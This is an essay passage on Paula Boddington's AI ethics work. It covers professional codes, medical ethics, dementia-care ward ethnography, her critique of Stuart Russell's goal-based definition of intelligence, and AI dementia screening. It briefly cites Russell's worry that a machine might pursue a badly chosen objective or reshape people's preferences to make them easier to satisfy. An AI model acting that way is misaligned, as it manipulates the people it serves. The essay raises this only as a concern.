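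Her preference seems right, though a standard has limits too. According to the project's University of Oxford website, general principles such as Asilomar's may have little effect on people who choose to ignore them. The same is true of a voluntary standard, unless a customer or a regulator requires it. An engineer can also follow a process faithfully and still build something harmful.

Codes of ethics for AI multiplied after 2017. In a 2023 interview, *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence Books*, Warburton asked Boddington what had changed since their first interview. She replied that there were now so many codes that some people kept track of them. She also described "a big rush to regulate", particularly in the European Union, whose AI Act became law the following year. Companies increasingly said they were "doing ethics", but she cautioned that this sometimes meant only having a board looking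 at it.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman is gloomier in the 2026 collection that Nyholm and colleagues edited. He counts hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles, and observes that companies have kept releasing more powerful systems ever faster while cutting or sidelining safety teams. He blames the shift of power from governments to companies, governments' fear of driving innovation abroad, and the weakness of international institutions. He makes largely the same point as Boddington about institutional backing, but on a much larger scale. Chesterman thinks improvement will require different incentives or a crisis.

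AI companies now write documents that describe how a model should behave, and these differ from codes for developers. A code might require a developer to report a dangerous fault. A document about behaviour might state which requests the model should refuse, and the company can use it in training. It addresses the machine behaviour that Boddington thought ordinary professional codes left out, and if the training works well, it gives developers back some of the control they lacked. But a company cannot discipline a model for misconduct as a professional body disciplines a doctor. People still have to answer for what the model does, so such a document can't replace a code for the people who train and release the model.

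### How far medicine is a model

The Oxford team had proposed to learn from medicine, but Boddington knew of a field where this had gone badly. In her 2017 article she wrote that the regulation of social science had "suffered greatly from being squeezed into a model" taken from medical research, and that this had probably hampered much valid work. A medical researcher can explain a drug trial to each participant and collect a signature, but a sociologist who spends months observing a hospital ward cannot easily do so with every visitor and porter, and may not know at the start what she will end up studying. A committee that insists on the medical procedure could stop her research without protecting anyone.

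Boddington concluded that AI regulators should make sure "the shoe fits the foot". She did not want ethics to become about banning things, and said badly judged restrictions on AI could hamper efforts to stop people who would misuse it. Her view is consistent with the project's plan, since a failed attempt to copy medical rules also offers lessons. But it leaves open how much of medical ethics is worth adopting.

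She returned to the question in 2026, in a debate with Thomas Grote, a philosopher at the University of Tübingen, published in the same collection as Chesterman's chapter. In her chapter, Boddington asks what AI ethics can learn from medical ethics, bioethics and animal ethics. As Nyholm and colleagues summarise it, she argues that these long-established fields offer useful resources for the ethics of AI and can also help people see why AI presents particularly difficult questions. Grote is mostly sceptical that bioethics can guide the method of AI ethics, because he thinks ethical issues in AI have a different structure.

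Grote and Boddington disagree less than they seem to. Grote's doubt is about method, and someone can borrow cases, concepts and warnings from bioethics without adopting its method. Boddington has argued since 2016 that AI raises distinctive problems, and her argument from control depends on a difference between AI and medicine. Privacy is a good case for her side. She told Warburton that many of the issues in AI are about the use of human data, which people in genetics and genomics had studied for a long time. The same question arises when a company trains a model on patients' records, and starting again would waste that earlier work.

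The X-ray system better supports Grote's side. Much of medical ethics concerns a doctor and a patient who can talk to each other, and consent fits that relationship well. But if one system reads scans in 500 hospitals, a single fault can affect patients who have never heard of the developer, and their doctors may have had no say in how the system works. Public health is also an older field that AI ethics can draw on, and it offers a closer comparison than consent between doctor and patient, since its officials also make decisions for whole populations. Boddington had noted on the project website that the principles of public health can conflict with respect for individual autonomy.

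## Dementia care, teaching and the meaning of intelligence

While Boddington was writing about a robot that helped patients drink, her colleagues at Cardiff were studying the kind of hospital ward where it might be used. Katie Featherstone led the research, and Andy Northcott of De Montfort University in Leicester collaborated on it. By 2024 all three worked at the University of West London. The team uses ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time in one place, watching what people do and asking them about it. According to Boddington, the team had observed wards in England and Wales for more than 500 days by 2025.

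### Continence care in five hospitals

Patients with dementia often need help getting to a toilet and may struggle to ask for it. In *The canary in the coal mine*, Boddington and Featherstone (2018) treated continence care as an early sign of whether a ward was looking after them with dignity. They drew on 154 days of observation in five hospitals of different sizes, about 600,000 words of fieldwork notes, and 436 short interviews with 155 people, including staff, carers and patients. The researchers also followed ten patients throughout their stay.

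In one case, an 88-year-old woman with dementia and a broken hip asked for the toilet. A nurse and a healthcare assistant gently helped her onto a commode to wheel her to the bathroom. Two junior doctors then stood in front of her, told her a scan showed signs of a stroke and that she would probably move to another unit, and left. She looked blank until the nurse explained in simpler words. Boddington and Featherstone thought the doctors' rank allowed them to put their own timetable first.

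Other patients lost control in smaller ways. When an 82-year-old woman said she might need the toilet, a nurse checked the records and told her she had already opened her bowels that day. The woman began to doubt what she felt. As a 77-year-old man with little speech shouted "HEY", an assistant went from asking whether he minded her checking his pad to telling him she must. Boddington and Featherstone called this "a charade of agency", but credited the assistant for talking to him throughout. She seems to have had little choice, since leaving him in a wet pad would also have harmed him.

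They concluded that dignity depends on how people treat each other in a particular place, so a patient's illness can't fully explain its loss. They also found that indignity spreads to the assistants who do the cleaning. These assistants do the most to restore a patient's dignity, but their work has low status and few people acknowledge it. When a blind man of 99 thanked one of them and called her a genius, she was very surprised.

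The study shows how these things happen but doesn't measure how often. It also has no comparison group of patients without dementia. One of its examples of staff offering too few options is a 74-year-old man whose family had to explain that he could get to the bathroom with help. The paper describes him as having lung disease and doesn't mention dementia, so some of the problem may be the way wards treat frail old people in general. Staff also knew Featherstone was watching, and one assistant who was following a patient's preferences turned to her to point this out. If being watched made staff more careful, ordinary care may be worse than the care recorded in the notes.

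A later study by the three researchers gives the findings some support. It covered six wards in three hospitals over a year, according to the University of West London. The nursing publisher RCNi reported its main finding, that staff routinely put patients with dementia in incontinence pads whether or not the patients needed them.

### The patient a ward expects

For more than 25 years, British hospitals have talked about treating people with dementia as persons. The sociologists Paul Higgs and Chris Gilleard proposed dropping the term "personhood" from dementia care. They argued that philosophers' accounts of personhood contradict each other, and that basing care on such a confused idea could weaken the basic moral duty to look after people.

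Boddington, Northcott and Featherstone (2023) replied in *Personhood as projection*, which appeared in print in March 2024. They thought the contradictions were a reason to keep the concept of personhood. Accounts that emphasise the body and relationships help an observer notice what a patient can still do, while those that emphasise rational choice help explain the demands on a ward where staff expect patients to say what they want and fit in with the timetable. A patient who can't do this may seem less of a person, even if he knows exactly what he wants.

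On the wards, they found that neither account described how staff saw patients. Staff worked towards an imagined "good" patient, a rational older person who shared the medical team's aims and whom treatment would restore. This imagined patient is the projection in the paper's title. Real patients may never have been like that, so they are bound to fall short of the ideal.

For example, a man tries to get out of bed to use the toilet. A nurse tells him he doesn't need to, because he is wearing a pad. He tries again, so staff raise the bedrails, and he is more likely to fall when he climbs over them. His efforts now look like proof that he is irrational, which seems to justify more restraint. Sociologists call this "looping", and Boddington notes that such patients were common enough to have a name, "climbers".

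This explains well what goes wrong, but it doesn't fully answer Higgs and Gilleard. A researcher could describe the same pattern as a clash between the patient and the role the ward gives him, without mentioning personhood. Boddington and colleagues also admit that the wards still strikingly resemble those the psychoanalyst Isabel Menzies Lyth described in the 1950s, so decades of talk about persons may have changed little. Their best reply is that targets, staff shortages and the duty to record falls would stop any concept, however clear, from improving care, but if so, replacing the word wouldn't help much either.

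In 2024, the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby argued that bioethicists should stop talking about personhood because it tends to confuse and offend. Matthews (2024) replied in *Personhood, Dementia, and Bioethics* that this advice applies mainly to private settings and that people still need theories of personhood elsewhere.

### A textbook and an essay

Boddington also raised questions about human nature with people who might build AI. She told Warburton that *AI Ethics: A Textbook* (2023) grew out of her teaching on a master's course in philosophy and AI. She wrote it mainly for students of computing and engineering, but tried to make it accessible to arts and social science students and the general public. The book also introduces ethics and discusses what intelligence is and why people value it.

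According to its publisher, Boddington's *AI Ethics* also covers regulation, religion and culture, and includes case studies and numerous exercises. Some exercises are for a class and others for a reader working alone. She included summaries so that people could skim the 522-page book and find what they needed.

Andrzej Dąbrowski, a philosopher in Kraków, reviewed Boddington's *AI Ethics* in five pages for an issue of the journal *ARGUMENT* on AI and transhumanism (Dąbrowski, 2023, *Paula BODDINGTON, AI ethics*). A German bookseller's page for the book quotes another reviewer, who called it "timely and essential" and particularly valuable for students and teachers. Booksellers choose flattering quotations, so this is weak evidence of how most readers received it.

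She had already written for a general audience about the value of intelligence. In *Moral technology*, an essay for Aeon, Boddington (2019) imagined a five-year-old boy helping his grandmother make biscuits. He cuts them out badly, so he tells the family robot to take over. It quickly learns to cut them perfectly, but his grandmother is rather disappointed, presumably because she cared more about making biscuits with him than about how they turned out.

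### Intelligence as success

Boddington developed this thought in her 2025 conference paper, which starts from a definition by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a leading textbook on AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell defines people as intelligent to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve their objectives. Boddington points out that this leaves the choice of objectives outside intelligence, so a master criminal can be extremely intelligent. It also makes intelligence a matter of degree, which invites people to rank each other.

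Russell applies the same definition to machines, but he spends much of his book warning against building machines that fit it, because one that is very good at pursuing a badly chosen objective could do enormous harm. He and Boddington therefore agree that skill in reaching goals is not enough. Her argument depends on the definition as it applies to humans, which he keeps.

She then connects Russell's definition with accounts of the person, such as Dennett's, that emphasise rational agency. If a rational agent is someone who has objectives and pursues them effectively, the result is what Boddington calls a "success" conception of the person, "which some fail". She claims that Russell's definition fits easily with tests of personhood, though he didn't propose one, and that enthusiasm for AI may make such tests more influential.

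The hospital observations are her main evidence that people apply such a test. When a patient with dementia got out of bed, staff often saw it as "wandering", even if he was going to the toilet or wanted to stretch his legs. The observations do not show that ideas from AI influenced the staff. Menzies Lyth described similar wards long before AI was part of everyday life, and the pressure to prevent falls is a simpler explanation.

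The cases also raise two different problems. A man on his way to the toilet has an objective and is taking sensible steps towards it, so he is acting intelligently by Russell's definition. The staff have failed to see his purpose, and applying the definition more carefully would correct them. A woman who walks up and down because there is nothing else to do is a better counterexample to the definition, since she may have no goal beyond the walk. Boddington asks why her walking should not count as rational agency too.

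She concludes from such cases that a view of people based on achieving objectives leaves out much of what matters about them, including whether the goals are worth having. It also barely accounts for things people do for their own sake, such as whittling a stick by a campfire to see how it turns out.

### Painting, habit and thought

Boddington's fullest example comes from painting workshops for people with dementia, which she studied with Megan Wyatt. A researcher who was also an artist led the sessions and painted beside the participants. Some could talk about what they were doing, while others had little speech. They adjusted the tip of the brush, thickened or thinned the paint, and often concentrated for long periods. One said that each stroke gave the picture expression, and added "might as well slosh it on". Many became visibly less anxious.

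Art theorists use the term "material thinking" for knowledge that people gain by handling materials and find hard to put into words. Boddington thinks the painters showed this kind of knowledge. They developed their ideas as they saw what the paint did, rather than efficiently carrying out a finished plan.

A defender of Russell could reply that the painters achieved their objective of enjoying themselves, and that the grandmother's objective could have been to spend an afternoon with the boy. This reply saves the definition, but if every absorbing activity counts as achieving an objective, someone happily sloshing paint may score as highly as an engineer finishing a bridge. The definition then no longer supports the usual ranking of people by intelligence, a result Boddington might welcome.

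Another objection is that the painters' behaviour was habit and involved no real thought. Someone who has handled brushes all her life may keep using them after losing much of her ability to reason. The sociologist Pia Kontos, whose work Boddington uses, reached a similar view of Willem de Kooning, who continued to paint after he developed dementia. She thought his "painterly hand" survived because it was so deeply ingrained.

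Habit alone would lead a person to repeat familiar movements, so the best evidence against the objection is a suitable response to something new. The painters' adjustments to the paint are evidence of this kind, but Boddington does not say in her short account whether the participants had painted before, which makes the evidence weaker. Some of Kontos's observations in care homes are more convincing. One resident had not spoken for a long time, but when the woman beside her became distressed, she put a hand on the other woman's arm and sang a lullaby. The song was surely an old habit, but she sang it in response to someone's need for comfort.

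The evidence still depends on sympathetic observers. An artist who hopes to find thought in a brushstroke may overestimate how much is there, and Kontos herself described people with dementia as engaging with the world through activity "rather than contemplation or reflection". Boddington responds by widening the idea of cognition to include such activity. This risks settling the dispute by changing what the word means, but a sharp division between habit and thought is doubtful anyway, since a pianist relies on habits built over thousands of hours and still listens and adjusts while playing.

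Even if people painted entirely out of habit, painting calmed them and gave them pleasure. Boddington's argument is about what intelligence is worth, so more capable AI would not settle it. A machine that painted better than everyone in the room would not make the workshop less valuable to them, just as the robot's perfect biscuits did not please the grandmother.

### The disagreement with Russell

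Boddington agrees with Russell about the purpose of AI safety. Some people in AI are not much troubled by the prospect of machines replacing humanity, but she told Warburton that she and Russell were both "on the side of humans". She also thought his solution was generally good. He wants machines to serve human preferences while remaining unsure what those preferences are, so that they keep checking. Designed this way, the enchanted broom in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice would stop and ask whether the apprentice really wanted more water.

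Her first disagreement is about how a machine would learn what people want. Russell proposes that it observe their behaviour, but people often act against their own wishes. Someone may reach for another doughnut while wishing she didn't want it, and an observer has to decide which preference should count. Boddington suggested that social scientists, psychologists and novelists could help with this.

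Russell deals with part of this problem in *Human Compatible*. He accepts that people are often irrational and thinks a machine should learn how human thinking goes wrong, then allow for it. One of his examples is Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016. Some of Lee's moves guaranteed his defeat, but it would be absurd to infer that he wanted to lose, rather than that he couldn't always find the right move.

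The example is fairly easy because everyone knows what a Go champion wants. A man with dementia who climbs over his bedrail is much harder to interpret. A machine that assumed he was thinking clearly would infer that he wanted to get up, while one that assumed he was confused could infer very little, and his behaviour fits both assumptions. Russell's machine would at least stay uncertain and might ask him. If he couldn't answer, it would need the patient observation that Featherstone's team practised and some knowledge of his life before hospital.

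Boddington also doubts that value comes entirely from human preferences. She acknowledged in the interview that many philosophers hold this view, and did not argue against it in detail. Her hospital research suggests an argument. Suppose staff tell a woman so often to use her pad that she stops wanting to go to the toilet. Her care now satisfies her preference, but something still seems wrong with it. Russell recognises that outside pressure can change people's preferences, and worries that machines might change them to make them easier to satisfy. He could appeal to what the woman wanted before, but would then have to explain why her earlier preference matters more.

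### AI in dementia care

In her 2025 chapter on dementia care, Boddington considers how AI might affect patients like these. Researchers are developing systems that look for signs of dementia in people's speech and sleep, and in how they walk or even make toast. Some hope to detect the disease decades before symptoms appear. Boddington accepts that better diagnosis could be very useful, but she also imagines a barrister who has just won a High Court case when an app reports a decline that neither the barrister nor her colleagues can detect.

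A diagnosis can change how other people treat a patient. Some wards put a picture of a forget-me-not or a butterfly above the beds of patients with dementia, to remind staff that these patients might need more help. Staff tended to take the picture as a sign of advanced dementia and underestimated what the patient could do, and some stopped talking to the patient. An AI system that labelled far more people could spread this problem well beyond hospitals. Boddington therefore wants public debate about such labels before screening becomes routine in health care.

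She is also cautious about the promise that AI will do routine work and leave nurses more time for patients. During a quiet period on one ward, a healthcare assistant organised a "race night" for three men with dementia, using horse races on a games console. Senior nurses reprimanded the assistant, and a doctor complained that his timetable was delayed and insisted that the men go back to bed. There was time for the race night, but the people in charge did not think it was a proper use of that time.

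Boddington recommends that hospitals recognise conversation and personal care as part of their work, and let staff fit care around patients' bodies instead of a fixed timetable. She says anyone introducing AI should study the ward first and make sure that data on falls, for example, doesn't become a reason to restrain people more. She also wants designers to take seriously a patient's wish to use the toilet instead of a pad.

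These recommendations are sensible, although the evidence for them comes from existing wards, not from trials of AI. The one about conversation may be the hardest to follow. Featherstone and Northcott found that the tasks valued on wards were those that staff could record, which did not include talking to patients. A hospital could record conversations to show that they matter, but nurses would then have another target and might hurry through a chat with one patient to record the next.
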